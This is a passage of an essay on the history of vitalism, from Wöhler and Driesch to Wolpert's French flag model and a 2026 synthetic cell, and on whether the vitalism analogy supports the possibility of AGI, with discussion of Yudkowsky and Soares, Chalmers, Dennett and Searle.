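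Ramberg examined 33 American textbooks from 1922 to 1996. Thirty mentioned Wöhler's synthesis, and 21 mentioned the vital force or a gulf between organic and inorganic chemistry. He suggests that the story has lasted because it gives organic chemistry a hero and a founding date, because it suited German chemists who wanted the subject to have begun in Germany, and because textbook writers copy from one another.

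The myth probably has some basis in what Wöhler and his friends believed, since Ramberg thinks that Kopp and Kolbe heard the story from them. He also mentions the possibility that most chemists had already stopped believing in a vital force by 1828, so nobody thought its rejection worth announcing. Either way, no single experiment could have refuted vitalism, because it was a group of claims that differed from one scientist to the next.

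### Driesch's sea urchins

The best argument for vitalism came much later, from an experimenter who had begun as a mechanist. In the 1880s the German biologists August Weismann and Wilhelm Roux proposed that the nucleus of an egg contains a complicated structure that corresponds to the parts of the future body. They thought cell division split this structure up, so that each cell received only the portion for the parts it would form. To test this, Roux killed one cell of a two-cell frog embryo with a hot needle. In 1888 he reported that the other cell had grown into half an embryo.

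Hans Driesch tried a similar experiment on sea urchins in 1891. His own account is in Gifford Archives' *The Foundations of the Physiology of Development*. He shook the eggs violently at the two-cell stage, which killed one of the cells or separated the pair. At first each surviving cell divided as half of a normal embryo would, into a hemisphere with half the usual number of cells. That evening the rim began to bend inwards, and by the next morning the hemisphere had become a small, complete, hollow sphere. Driesch still expected half an animal to develop. A day later he found a whole embryo of the next stage, small but otherwise normal, which grew into a small, whole larva.

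He also showed that one of the first four cells can form a complete larva. When he pressed eggs between glass plates, the eight cells lay in a flat sheet instead of two rings of four. The eggs still developed normally, although the cells had different neighbours than usual. He also fused two embryos into one giant larva. The American biologist Thomas Hunt Morgan repeated Roux's frog experiment and found that the surviving cell could form a whole embryo if he turned the egg over, so Roux's half-embryo had depended on the conditions of the experiment.

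*On the Heuristic Value of Hans Driesch's Vitalism* (Bolduc, 2023) shows that Driesch at first expected a mechanical explanation. In 1894 he proposed one himself, in which parts of the embryo send each other chemical and mechanical signals. He gave up on it after cutting older embryos in two and finding that each piece formed a complete gut with the right proportions, even when he had removed a region that his model required for orientation. In 1899 he declared himself a vitalist.

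Driesch summed up the facts in a formula:

fate of cell X = f(s, l, E)

Here *s* is the size of the whole piece of tissue, *l* is the cell's position in it, and *E* is whatever makes the result a normal animal of that species. He then argued that *E* could not be a machine:

1. If physics and chemistry alone guide development, the embryo contains a machine, meaning a specific arrangement of physical and chemical parts.
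2. An experimenter can cut an early embryo in many different places, and each sufficiently large piece forms a whole animal. So every such piece contains the complete machine.
3. These pieces overlap, so the same bit of tissue must be able to serve as any part of the machine, depending on where the cut falls.
4. No machine remains the same machine when someone removes or rearranges its parts at will.
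5. Therefore the embryo does not contain such a machine, and something other than physics and chemistry guides it.

Driesch named this other factor "entelechy", a word he took from Aristotle. He held that it has no location in space and insisted that it is not a force or a form of energy. In his account, it guides the embryo to its proper form by holding back some of the possible chemical reactions and letting others go ahead.

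The experiments were sound, and Weismann's theory could be reconciled with them only by adding many assumptions. The weakness of Driesch's argument is that it works by elimination. He showed that no machine he could think of would behave like an embryo, and concluded that no machine could.

### How an embryo can do what Driesch thought impossible

Driesch had assumed that the parts of a machine must differ from the start, as the wheels of a clock do. But every part could contain the same complete instructions and follow different portions of them in different places. A piece of such a system can form a whole because it still has all the instructions. Muller (1996), in *From the Aristotelian soul to genetic and epigenetic information*, observes that lecturers now give students this explanation almost automatically, telling them that each cell of the embryo has the whole set of genes. Driesch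 could not have given this explanation, because in 1891 the chromosomes were an unknown mixture of molecules, and biologists began to speak of genetic information only in the second half of the twentieth century.

The full set of genes explains why a cell could become any part of the body, but to become a particular part, a cell also needs some physical sign of where it is.

The American zoologist Charles Child suggested in 1915 that the sign might be a gradient in the rate of metabolism, which would fall steadily from one end of the tissue to the other. His theory explained less than he had hoped, but other gradients proved important. Hans Spemann and Hilde Mangold found another mechanism, induction, in which one piece of tissue determines what its neighbours become. Mangold grafted a small piece from a particular region of one newt embryo onto a different part of another. The tissue around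 the graft, which would normally have become something else, formed a second embryo. In 1961 Jacques Monod and François Jacob described how genes switch one another on and off, so that cells with identical genes can turn into different tissues.

The British biologist Lewis Wolpert put these ideas together in 1969 with a puzzle about the French flag. A row of cells, each able to turn blue, white or red, has to form a flag with three equal stripes, however many cells there are. One solution uses a chemical whose concentration *c* falls from 1 at the left end to 0 at the right:

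c = 1 − x/L

where *x* is a cell's distance from the left end and *L* is the length of the row. Every cell follows the same rule. It turns blue if *c* is above two thirds, red if *c* is below one third, and white otherwise. Thirty cells then form stripes of ten. If someone cuts away half the row and the new ends return to concentrations of 1 and 0, the gradient becomes steeper and the remaining fifteen cells form stripes of five. The result is a whole flag at half the size, like Driesch's larva.

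Driesch's formula fits this mechanism well. The length *L* is his *s*, the distance *x* is his *l*, and the rule that every cell follows takes the place of *E*. Wolpert suggested in 1985 that *E* was the genetic programme in each cell. So step 4 of Driesch's argument is false. A system of identical units can still work after many of them are lost or rearranged, because each unit's job depends on its surroundings and is not built into it.

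Christiane Nüsslein-Volhard and her colleagues found a real gradient of this kind in the fruit fly in the 1980s. The mother's *bicoid* gene leads to a protein most concentrated at the front of the egg, and this protein switches on different genes at different concentrations. Real embryos are more complicated than Wolpert's flag, and he later admitted that his original theory tried to explain too much. Driesch had also exaggerated the problem. Bolduc reports Child's objection that pieces of an embryo are never quite equivalent, and that only pieces of a certain size form an animal with nearly normal proportions.

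Most biologists had abandoned entelechy long before anyone found these mechanisms. Nobody could measure it or derive a new prediction from it, whereas gradients and grafts led to further experiments. As late as 1983, the biologists Peter and Jean Medawar rejected vitalism but conceded that Driesch's lectures were a reminder of how much about development remained unexplained.

### Whether a machine can reproduce itself

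A related argument concerned heredity. In *Mechanism, Life and Personality* (1913), the British physiologist J. S. Haldane argued that a mechanist must suppose that a germ cell contains an immensely complicated mechanism that can divide repeatedly without losing its structure, which he considered absurd. Others shared the intuition that no machine could reproduce itself. It seems plausible for two reasons. Factory machines are usually more complicated than the products they make. And a machine that builds a copy of itself from a plan seems to need a plan that includes a copy of the plan, which must include another copy, and so on without end.

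The mathematician John von Neumann showed how to avoid both problems in a 1948 lecture, *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*. His machine floats among a plentiful supply of spare parts and has three components:

- A constructor, A, builds any machine whose description someone gives it.
- A copier, B, duplicates any description.
- A controller, C, operates the other two in the right order.

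Call the three together D, and write d(D) for a description of D, perhaps on a long tape. The complete automaton is D with this tape inside it, and it reproduces as follows:

1. C gives the tape to A, which follows it as instructions and builds a new D.
2. C gives the tape to B, which copies it symbol by symbol without carrying out any of the instructions.
3. C puts the copy into the new D and releases it.

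There are now two machines that each consist of D and d(D), and the new one can repeat the process. The endless series of plans never begins, because the tape describes only D and not the tape itself. The process uses the same tape twice, once as instructions to follow and once as text to copy. In the same way, a cook can bake a cake from a recipe and then photocopy the recipe for a friend, even if the recipe doesn't include instructions for photocopying.

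The scheme also allows for change. If the tape describes D together with another device F, each generation builds both. An accidental change in the description of F passes to all later generations, much like a mutation, so descendants can become more complicated than their ancestors. Von Neumann later worked out a detailed design on an endless grid of squares, each in one of 29 states and changing by fixed rules. His colleague Arthur Burks completed and published it in 1966, after von Neumann's death.

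An abstract design of this kind doesn't explain how animals reproduce, but it refutes the claim that no mechanism could reproduce itself. In the years after James Watson and Francis Crick described the structure of DNA in 1953, biologists discovered that living cells use a similar method. A cell uses its DNA as instructions for making proteins, and copies the same DNA before it divides.

### How vitalists retreated

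Vitalists rarely gave up all their claims at once. According to LaPorte, eighteenth-century vitalists claimed that physics and chemistry could not explain any phenomenon of life or mind, while their opponents claimed only that physics and chemistry could explain many of these phenomena. By the nineteenth century, the opponents claimed that these sciences could explain all of them, and vitalists defended a shrinking number of exceptions. A vitalist who conceded that chemistry could explain urea could still cite fermentation, and one who also conceded fermentation could still cite the development of the embryo. Driesch accepted that physics and chemistry explain part of that development.

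The claim that living bodies contain special forces failed mainly because nobody found any. In the 1890s the physiologist Max Rubner measured the heat dogs gave off and found that it closely matched the energy in their food, with no surplus for a vital force to supply. Driesch avoided this kind of test by denying that entelechy was energy. He compared it to Maxwell's demon, an imaginary being that sorts fast molecules from slow ones. But Muller points out that Driesch did not realise such a demon would have to use energy to measure each molecule's speed.

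The French physiologist Claude Bernard held that everything in the body obeys physics and chemistry, but that biology has its own questions and point of view. He called this position "physical vitalism", and many biologists and philosophers still hold a similar view without calling it vitalism. LaPorte concludes that the word has narrowed to cover only the claims that scientists rejected, which makes the defeat of vitalism look more complete than it was. Some vitalists had also argued from conscious experience and free will, and the discovery of enzymes, gradients and genes did not answer those arguments.

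## The vitalism analogy as an argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the risks of AI, drew a general lesson from vitalism in 2007. He complained that "vital force" only sounds like an explanation. Someone who asks why a hand moves and hears "vital force" has learned nothing, and couldn't even predict from it whether a moving hand gives off heat or absorbs it. Yudkowsky compared this to a comedy by Molière in which a physician says that a drug puts people to sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power. He listed four signs of a "mysterious answer":

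1. It ends people's curiosity without telling them what to expect.
2. It has no moving parts, because it names a substance or a force and describes no mechanism.
3. The people who offer it take pride in their ignorance and speak of the phenomenon as beyond ordinary science.
4. The phenomenon is as mysterious after the answer as it was before.

In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares applied the lesson to machines. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they warn that AI smarter than humans could destroy humanity. On a page of its online supplement, *Special Behavior is Built out of Mundane Parts*, they respond to readers who think such AI is impossible. Some people see that no single transistor is impressive and conclude that intelligence must need something more. Yudkowsky and Soares call this the vitalists' mistake, because "profound things are built out of mundane parts". They admit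 in a note that the history of vitalism was probably more complex than the story about urea.

The vitalism analogy combines three arguments: an induction from mysteries that scientists have solved, an objection that the rival explanation is empty, and a point about ignorance. Any one of them could fail even if the others hold.

### What Kelvin believed

Yudkowsky's main example of a vitalist, in both 2007 and 2025, is Lord Kelvin, one of the founders of thermodynamics. Kelvin wrote that the way living things affect matter was "infinitely beyond the range" of anything scientists had yet investigated.

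The same passage begins with Kelvin's opinion that an animal's body "does not act as a thermodynamic engine". He was right that muscles are not heat engines, though the claim sounds like vitalism. A steam engine burns fuel to make heat and then turns some of the heat into motion. In 1852 Kelvin argued that muscles turn the chemical energy in food into motion without first making heat, probably by electrical means. He also denied that animals have any inherent power to produce motion, since the energy comes from what they eat. But he did consider the power of the will to direct particles inside the body to be beyond physics, along with the growth of generation after generation of plants from a single seed.

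Kelvin still thought so in 1903. According to Today in Science History's *Science is not antagonistic to religion*, he was presiding at a lecture to a Christian association in London when the speaker said that science neither affirms nor denies a creative power. Kelvin replied that science does affirm one, and that biologists were coming back to a vital principle. He thought it absurd that atoms falling together by chance could make "a sprig of moss, a microbe or a living animal". He recalled asking Liebig, on a walk forty years earlier, whether the flowers around them grew by mere chemical force. Liebig had answered that he could no more believe that than believe a botany book grew the same way.

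The Auckland Star's *Life and Natural Law* (1903) recounts that several scientists wrote to the London *Times* to object. William Thiselton-Dyer, the botanist who directed Kew Gardens, protested that Kelvin was wiping out everything Darwin had achieved. The physiologist John Burdon-Sanderson wrote that Hermann von Helmholtz had already dealt the "deathblow" to the idea that life has laws of its own. *The Times* defended Kelvin, and the Star accused his critics of bigotry. Driesch, a respected biologist, had declared himself a vitalist four years earlier, so Kelvin was not entirely wrong about the trend. But Kelvin was a physicist speaking outside his field, and his remarks are poor evidence of what biologists believed.

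### The record of solved mysteries

Yudkowsky and Soares describe the history of science as a "winning streak". Their induction runs roughly as follows:

1. Fire, the movements of the stars, the chemistry of living things and skill at chess all once seemed deeply mysterious.
2. In each case, people found that ordinary parts were enough.
3. Intelligence is another mystery of this kind.
4. So ordinary parts are probably enough for intelligence too, and engineers can probably build it.

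A sound argument of this form would make AGI likely to be possible without proving it. How likely depends on how Yudkowsky and Soares chose their cases. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gave a simple rule for such inferences: if all *n* cases in a fair sample turned out the same way, the probability that the next one will too is

(n + 1) / (n + 2)

For twelve solved mysteries out of twelve, Laplace's rule gives 13/14, or about 93%. But the rule doesn't apply to a list of solved mysteries, because such a list is not a fair sample. If there were twenty mysteries to begin with and eight are still unsolved, the list would have twelve entries, and it would look the same even if the other eight were insoluble. A better test would start from everything that people in, say, 1850 called inexplicable or impossible, and count how many of those claims have turned out to be false. Yudkowsky and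 Soares offer no such count.

### Impossibility claims that held

Some claims of impossibility have survived every attempt to refute them.

| Claim | Grounds for it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can construct a square with the same area as a given circle, using only a straightedge and compass | A mathematical proof, completed in 1882 | Held |
| No machine can do work forever without a source of energy | The conservation of energy | Held |
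| No signal can travel faster than light | The theory of relativity | Held |
| Nobody will ever know the chemical composition of the stars (Auguste Comte, 1835) | Nobody could fetch a sample | Fell around 1860, when scientists learned to identify elements from starlight |
| No mechanism could copy itself as a germ cell does (J. S. Haldane, 1913) | Nobody could imagine such a mechanism | Fell in 1948, when von Neumann described one |

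The claims of impossibility that have held up rest on a proof or on a law that physicists have tested in many other ways, while those that turned out to be false rested on a gap in what people knew or could imagine at the time.

Kelvin claimed both that a certain kind of engine was impossible and that atoms could not produce a plant. The first claim was his 1851 version of the second law of thermodynamics, which says that "inanimate material agency" cannot get mechanical work out of matter by cooling it below the temperature of the coldest thing around it. A ship, for example, can't drive itself across the ocean by taking heat from the seawater and leaving ice behind. No engineer has ever found a way around this. Kelvin limited the law to inanimate things, but he suspected that it applied to living things too. In *On a Universal Tendency in Nature to the Dissipation of Mechanical Energy*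 (1852), he wrote that nothing inanimate can restore lost mechanical energy without wasting more elsewhere, and that living things "probably never" do so. A forum post by hyportnex, *When was Kelvin's vitalism rejected in physics?*, points out that Max Planck's 1897 version of the law did not mention inanimate agency at all. Kelvin's claim about engines therefore held even more widely than he had stated it, but his claim about plants rested on not seeing how atoms could produce one.

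The distinction is less clear than the table suggests. In 1775 the Paris Academy of Sciences stopped examining proposals for perpetual motion machines and for squaring the circle. Nobody had yet proved that the circle could not be squared, and physicists did not establish the conservation of energy until the 1840s. The academicians judged both impossible from a long series of failures, and they were right. Repeated failure can therefore be evidence of impossibility even before anyone can explain the failures, although it is weaker evidence than a law. Impossibility claims also hold only for the methods they cover. No chemical reaction turns lead into gold, but physicists can do it with a particle accelerator.

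A more important difference between perpetual motion and intelligence is that nobody has ever seen a perpetual motion machine, natural or artificial, whereas there are billions of human brains. The claim that no machine could think is therefore more like the claim that chemists could not make urea, which animals had been making all along. Claims that people can never reproduce something found in nature have a poor record. But if the induction covers only things that nature already does, the argument depends mostly on the existence of brains and rather little on the history of science.

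### Explaining life and building it

Premise 2 of the induction also combines two kinds of success, explaining something and building it. Astronomers explained the stars but nobody has made one, while engineers built machines that play chess. Knowing how something works does not always tell people how to build it. For example, chemists could make an organic compound from inorganic materials by 1845, and biologists knew the structure of DNA by 1953. Yet nobody had assembled a cell from non-living parts that could grow, copy its DNA and divide until Kate Adamala, Aaron Engelhart and their colleagues at the University of Minnesota announced one in July 2026.

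Quanta Magazine's *For the First Time, a Cell Built From Scratch Grows and Divides* (2026) describes how the cell, named SpudCell, works. Its body is a liposome, a hollow bubble of fatty membrane, which contains a small genome, a system for copying it, and a commercial set of 36 enzymes for reading DNA and making proteins. SpudCell can't produce most of the materials it needs, so the researchers supply other liposomes full of sugar, fats and ribosomes (the molecular machines that assemble proteins). A protein in SpudCell's membrane attracts these liposomes, which fuse with the cell and empty their contents into it.

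Division was the hardest step. Natural cells pull themselves apart with a network of protein fibres called the cytoskeleton, and nobody could get an artificial cell to do the same. Adamala borrowed a simpler method, in which proteins crowd onto the membrane until it bends and splits. SpudCell's own genes encode the proteins for both feeding and division. The physicist Tom Robinson told Science News, in *No, SpudCells aren't alive*, that nobody had previously put an artificial cell's growth and division under the control of its DNA.

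The researchers also gave some SpudCells a genetic change that increased production of the feeding protein. These cells grew faster and outcompeted the original type within five generations, according to the University of Minnesota's *World's first synthetic cell with a complete life cycle* (2026). The researchers had to introduce the change themselves because the enzyme that copies SpudCell's DNA makes too few errors to produce useful mutations.

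Adamala said that growth and replication evidently "do not need a mysterious magical spark", but she also says that SpudCells are "obviously not living". Youmshajekian (2026) reports in *Did scientists just create synthetic life?* that they take their ribosomes from the bacterium *E. coli* and falter after five rounds of division. One reason may be that their genome is split into seven pieces of DNA, and by then only about 30% of the cells have all seven. Nobody has made a working ribosome from scratch. A ribosome contains more than 50 proteins, and in bacteria about a third of ribosomes are making parts for other ribosomes. Adamala compares SpudCell to the Wright brothers' aeroplane and a modern cell to a Boeing Dreamliner.

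A vitalist could still object that the ribosomes came from a living thing and may have brought some vital power with them, as one could about the animal horn in Wöhler's experiment. Few biologists would take this seriously. Almost no one still argues that making a living cell from simple chemicals is impossible in principle, but people still can't do it 198 years after Wöhler identified his crystals as urea.

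AI engineers, unlike biologists, have built things that work well before understanding them: Yudkowsky and Soares note that nobody can explain much of what goes on inside language models. The slow progress towards artificial cells is therefore weak evidence about how long AGI will take. It does show that people can be right that something is possible and still be generations away from building it.

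### Whether the rival explanation is empty

Yudkowsky's complaint about vital force does not depend on any track record. Applied to minds, it becomes this argument:

1. A real explanation tells people what to expect, so some observations would count against it.
2. "Living things have a vital force" fits every observation equally well.
3. "Minds have something that no machine could have" is a statement of the same kind.
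4. So it gives nobody a reason to expect that a machine will fail to think.

This would remove one objection to AGI, but AGI could still be impossible, because people can give empty reasons for a true conclusion.

Premise 2 is only partly right about vitalism. Yudkowsky himself calls Wöhler's synthesis a major blow to the vitalists, which it could not have been if vitalism fit every possible result. The claim that only living tissue can make organic compounds was scientific, and it was false. As vitalists abandoned claims that others had tested, their theory predicted less. Premise 2 applies better to Driesch's entelechy, which had no location and no energy and so left experimenters very little to look for.

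Opponents of AGI differ in the same way. The complaint applies to someone who says that computers lack a spark, or who concedes that a program can paint attractive pictures but denies that they have "real soul". It doesn't apply to Penrose, who relies on a theorem, or to Landgrebe and Smith, who rely on the mathematics of complex systems. Their claims may be wrong, but they are specific enough to examine. The complaint also applies to supporters of AGI who say that intelligence "emerges" when enough simple parts interact but don't give a mechanism by saying which parts or which interactions.

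### Ignorance and the hidden coin

Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate their point about ignorance with a coin. If someone flips a coin and hides it, other people's ignorance of how it landed is a fact about them and not about the coin. The argument continues:

1. When people don't understand something, their ignorance is a fact about them.
2. Nobody understands in detail how brains produce intelligence.
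3. So the mystery is no evidence that intelligence involves anything beyond ordinary physical parts.

The vitalism analogy is a good reply to anyone who argues directly from "nobody knows how" to "no machine can". But ignorance about how the brain works is also no evidence that a computer could do what the brain does.

Premise 1 also has exceptions. Some ignorance results from the subject itself, as with uncomputable problems and quantum states that measurement cannot fully reveal. But researchers have proved that both of these limits exist, and anyone who claims that intelligence will stay mysterious forever needs a proof too.

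### Masi's defence of vitalism

A few writers deny that there was ever a mistake to repeat. Masi (2022), in *Vitalism and cognition in a conscious universe*, argues that biologists ignored vitalism without refuting it. Marco Masi, an independent scholar, does not claim that vitalism is true, only that science has not ruled it out. He gives up several versions of it, including the idea that only living things can make organic compounds and the idea that a vital force in the nerves makes muscles contract. What he defends is a set of five intuitions:

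- Living matter is fundamentally different from non-living matter, which is why nobody can define life.
- Mechanism alone cannot account for desire, will and purpose.
- The present laws of physics and chemistry cannot explain how life began.
- Mechanism alone cannot explain how bodies grow into their form.
- Mechanism alone cannot explain how evolution produced so many different forms.

Masi thinks that people dismiss vitalism for three poor reasons: that science cannot study something undetectable, that a vital principle is an unnecessary hypothesis, and that a mechanical explanation will turn up eventually. Against the third, he argues that the gaps in the mechanical explanation have grown. Biologists once hoped to find a blueprint of the body in its DNA, but the Human Genome Project showed that complex organisms do not have correspondingly more genes. He writes that DNA codes for "the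 ingredients not for the recipe". Electrical signals between cells help to shape organs, but nobody has a full theory of how.

He is right that an unnecessary hypothesis can still be true. But his evidence for growing gaps consists largely of mechanisms that biologists have discovered. Finding that electrical signals guide growth left them with more questions, but also with more knowledge. DNA contains no picture of the body, but this doesn't support vitalism either, since the cells in Wolpert's flag form three stripes by following a rule that contains no picture of a flag.

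Masi also wrote that a cell assembled from non-living parts, able to grow, reproduce, repair itself and respond to its surroundings, was "a very distant achievement, if possible at all". Four years later, SpudCell could grow and divide but not repair itself. In 2026, ScienceBlog reported another result that bears on his case. Zan Luthey-Schulten and her colleagues at the University of Illinois simulated the entire life cycle of a living bacterium with only 493 genes, from the copying of its DNA to its division. Their model represents molecules that move and react, and includes no vital principle.

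Masi could answer, as he does about artificial life in general, that reproducing a thing is not the same as understanding it. He could also say that a vital principle might be at work undetected. His suggestion that sleep might recharge a "vital body" shows the weakness of that answer. He observes that nobody has falsified the suggestion, but he doesn't say what a sleep researcher would find if it were false, so the lack of a falsification is little support for it. As with Ross's immaterial thinking, either a vital principle makes no difference to what bodies do, and is no obstacle to AGI, or physiologists should be able to detect it.

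### The burden of proof and the odds

The analogy shifts the burden of proof onto people who say that a machine cannot think because nobody can see how it could. Driesch and Haldane reasoned this way about embryos and heredity, and they were wrong. A better objection would have to offer a proof, a tested law or a particular process in the brain that no machine could reproduce. But people who say that a digital computer could think also have to support their claim, and the history of vitalism doesn't do that for them. Biologists' discovery that digestion, fermentation and growth are physical processes doesn't show that a computer can do whatever a brain does.

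The history of vitalism supports one premise of the main argument for AGI, that a physical system does the thinking. Scientists have explained so much of what bodies do without a special factor that it would be surprising if the brain needed one, though how surprising depends on how closely thinking resembles digestion and growth. But the history gives people who already accept the premise no reason to change their minds about AGI, and they include some of its firmest opponents. Landgrebe and Smith call themselves materialists, so they can reject vitalism completely and still maintain that nobody will ever write a program that has general intelligence.

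## Whether the analogy covers understanding and conscious experience

Digestion and growth are things bodies do, so biologists could explain them by finding out how bodies do them. Philosophers disagree about whether conscious experience is something brains do in the same sense. If it isn't, the failure of vitalism is no reason to expect a physical explanation of experience. A similar question about understanding matters more to AGI.

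### Functions and experience

In *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness*, Chalmers (1995) divided the problems of consciousness into easy ones and a hard one. The easy problems are to explain how people tell things apart, focus their attention, control their behaviour, report their own mental states, and sleep and wake. They are easy only by comparison. He expected them to take a century or two to solve, but researchers know what a solution would look like. Each of these abilities is a function (a role in producing behaviour), and to explain a function is to describe a mechanism that performs it.

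The hard problem is to explain why experience accompanies mental functions and behavior. When a driver approaches a red traffic light, the driver's brain classifies the light, and the driver stops and can say that the light is red. The driver also has the experience of seeing red. Chalmers argued that a complete account of the classifying, stopping and speaking would not explain why the driver has this experience. The philosopher Joseph Levine had named this the explanatory gap in 1983.

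Once biologists have explained how DNA stores hereditary information and passes it on, nobody can sensibly ask why DNA also works as genes, because a gene is whatever does that job. Chalmers argues that theories of the brain are different. Francis Crick and Christof Koch had suggested that neurons firing in step, 35 to 75 times a second, combine information about an object's colour with information about its shape. If they were right, they had explained how the brain combines information, but not why anyone experiences the result.

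Chalmers (2002), in *Consciousness and its Place in Nature*, put the argument in three lines:

1. Physical accounts explain at most structure and function.
2. Explaining structure and function is not enough to explain consciousness.
3. So no physical account can explain consciousness.

Chalmers argued in 1995 that explaining all the functions of the brain would still leave experience unexplained. He noticed that this sounds like vitalism, but replied that vitalists doubted whether physical mechanisms could perform the functions of life, such as reproduction, and that their doubts faded once biologists found the mechanisms. He has no doubt that physical mechanisms perform the functions of the brain. He added that vitalists had proposed a vital spirit to explain other things, so biologists could drop it when they found better explanations, whereas experience is itself one of the things that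 need explaining.

### A vitalist who asks about life itself

In *Facing Backwards on the Problem of Consciousness*, Dennett (1996) answered with an imaginary vitalist who argues as Chalmers does. The vitalist concedes that molecular biologists will explain reproduction, growth, metabolism and self-repair, but calls these the easy problems. He says the hard problem is life itself, since he can imagine something that does all these things and still isn't alive. Dennett thought one could only tell him, patiently, that he can't imagine what he says he can. Chalmers agrees that the vitalist is confused, and Dennett asked why Chalmers's own question about experience isn't the same confusion.

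Dennett also gave an example of a mistake that brain scientists had actually made. Visual analysis starts in the retina, but they used to treat vision like television, as if the eyes sent a picture to a screen somewhere in the brain and interpretation began only afterwards. Anyone who put off "the hard problem of perception" until the picture arrived would have been waiting to explain something that the supposedly easy work had already explained.

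Dennett's own view is a form of functionalism, which holds that a mental state is defined by what it does, whatever it is made of. When he listed what impressed him about his own consciousness, he included his delight in some things and dismay at others, sinking feelings of foreboding, tears at the memory of a death, and his inability to keep more than a few things in mind at once. He considered all of these to be functions or dispositions to perform functions. Without them, he wrote, nothing would be left except some people's "weird conviction" that there is an indescribable residue.

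Chalmers proposed that scientists treat experience as a basic feature of the world, like mass and electric charge, and look for laws that connect it with physical processes. Dennett compared this to "cutism", the theory that cuteness must be a basic property in physics because some things are just cute. He thought cutism was worse than vitalism, because vitalists at least wanted to explain reproduction and metabolism, which anyone can describe without mentioning a vital force.

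### What real vitalists wanted to explain

In *Moving Forward on the Problem of Consciousness* (1997), Chalmers replied that Dennett had to imagine his vitalist because real vitalists asked how a merely physical system could do such complicated things, not why life accompanies them. Chalmers later cited the British philosopher C. D. Broad, who in 1925 held that the functions of living things need a non-mechanical explanation. Broad was therefore a vitalist, but he also thought that being alive just means behaving in certain ways, and that consciousness is different.

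The history of biology supports Chalmers on this point. Driesch wanted to know how half an embryo can form a whole larva, and Haldane wanted to know how a germ cell can copy itself. Neither supposed that describing a mechanism that did these things would leave life itself unexplained.

But Dennett's objection does not require a real vitalist. He asks how people can know they have imagined all the functions without the experience, when the vitalist mistakenly thinks he has imagined all the functions without life. Chalmers answers that people observe only the structure and behaviour of things outside them, so they have no reason to believe in a further property of life. He says their own experience is the only case in which they observe something else. He complains that Dennett's list leaves out the most obvious items, such as the visual field and what an emotion feels like.

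Chalmers also doubts that Dennett's subtraction proves anything, and borrows an analogy from the philosopher Gregg Rosenberg. Colours have hue, saturation and brightness. Without hue, there may be nothing left worth calling a colour, but that doesn't make colour the same thing as hue. Likewise, experience might be impossible without functions and still be more than functions.

Chalmers admits that his arguments assume that experience exists. He thinks that Dennett has the burden of proof because most people share this assumption, including most respondents to an informal survey at Tufts, Dennett's own university. Such agreement is weak evidence, since Kelvin and Liebig felt equally sure that chemistry could not produce a flower. But people are better placed to know that they are in pain than to know what chemistry can do, and Dennett has not shown that they are wrong about what pain is like.

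Garrett (2006), in *What the History of Vitalism Teaches Us About Consciousness*, defends the comparison with vitalism against Chalmers's denial and argues that scepticism is called for, while LaPorte rejects the comparison.

### Whether experiments could close the gap

LaPorte compares digestion with pain. Digestion is the process of breaking food down into chemicals the body can absorb and use. If someone knows what is in a meal, what is in the stomach and intestines, and which reactions the laws of chemistry allow, they can work out that the food will break down and the body will absorb the products. They can't accept all this and still deny that digestion takes place.

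For pain, LaPorte uses the philosophers' stock example, which he admits is scientifically outdated. Suppose that certain nerve fibres, called C-fibres, always fire when people feel pain. A doctor might still come across a wounded soldier whose C-fibres fire normally but who tastes beer when they do. Scientists would have to revise their beliefs about pain, but might not have to revise their beliefs about when neurons fire. They therefore have to observe the connection between firing and pain and can't deduce it.

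LaPorte argues that the vitalist claims scientists refuted were always open to experiment. Kolbe, for example, could show that chemists can make acetic acid from inorganic materials without needing to know how living cells make it. Vitalists also claimed that consciousness requires an immaterial life spirit, and L. R. Wheeler still used this as one of his main arguments for vitalism in 1939. No discovery about mechanisms answered it. The question of how matter can feel is therefore an old part of the dispute over vitalism that biologists left unsolved, rather than a new problem that resembles one they solved.

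LaPorte draws the contrast a little too sharply. He says the dispute over development was about whether mechanical laws explain it, not about how any such laws could. Yet Driesch and Haldane felt certain that no possible mechanism could explain development, and both were wrong. That is a reason to distrust the same certainty about experience, and it gives the analogy some force even against Chalmers. But the certainty about embryos faded because people thought of mechanisms such as Wolpert's flag. Anyone who follows Wolpert's rule can see why it must produce three stripes, but nobody has described even a toy mechanism that makes it clear why pain must result.

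The gap doesn't prove that experience is non-physical. Many physicalists, who hold that everything is physical or fixed by physical facts, accept the gap and say it lies in people's concepts. On their view pain is a brain state, just as water is H<sub>2</sub>O, and scientists can discover this even though nobody could have worked it out from the meaning of "pain". Chalmers objects that someone who knew all the physical facts could deduce that water is H<sub>2</sub>O, but would have to accept without explanation that pain is a brain state. Other physicalists expect the gap to close one day.

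### What the dispute leaves for intelligence

Chalmers's reply exempts conscious experience from the vitalism analogy, but not intelligence. He counts learning as a function, and says that to explain it we need only a neural or computational mechanism by which a system's abilities change in response to information from its surroundings. He says the same about perception, memory and language. Everything in the definition of AGI is therefore a function, like reproduction and digestion. A person can accept all that Chalmers says about experience and still think that people repeat the vitalists' mistake when they call it impossible for a machine to learn to prove theorems because they can't see how it could.

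Someone who denies that AGI is possible could avoid this conclusion by saying that thinking is more than performing functions. John Searle argued for this with his Chinese room thought experiment.

### The Chinese room

In the 1970s Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale wrote programs that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, which arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out of the restaurant without paying. When asked whether he ate the hamburger, people answer no, although the story doesn't say. Schank's program could also answer such questions, because it contained information about what usually happens in restaurants. Some researchers concluded that the program literally understood the story. Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, called their position "strong AI". He had no objection to "weak AI", the use of computers as tools for studying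 the mind.

Searle asked what it would be like to do the program's work himself:

1. He knows no Chinese and sits locked in a room with a pile of Chinese writing. To him the characters are meaningless squiggles.
2. People outside pass in more Chinese writing, along with rules in English for matching the new symbols to the old ones by their shapes.
3. They pass in a third set of symbols, with rules that tell him which symbols to hand back.
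4. Unknown to him, they call the original pile a script, the next set a story, the last set questions, and the symbols he hands back answers. They call the rules a program.
5. In time the rules become so good, and he becomes so good at following them, that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's.

Searle would still not understand a word of Chinese, even though he would be doing everything a computer does when it runs the program. He concluded that running a program, however good, is never enough for understanding. The Soviet writer Anatoly Dneprov had used a similar idea in a 1961 story, in which a stadium full of people pass signals to one another and together translate a sentence from Portuguese, a language none of them knows.

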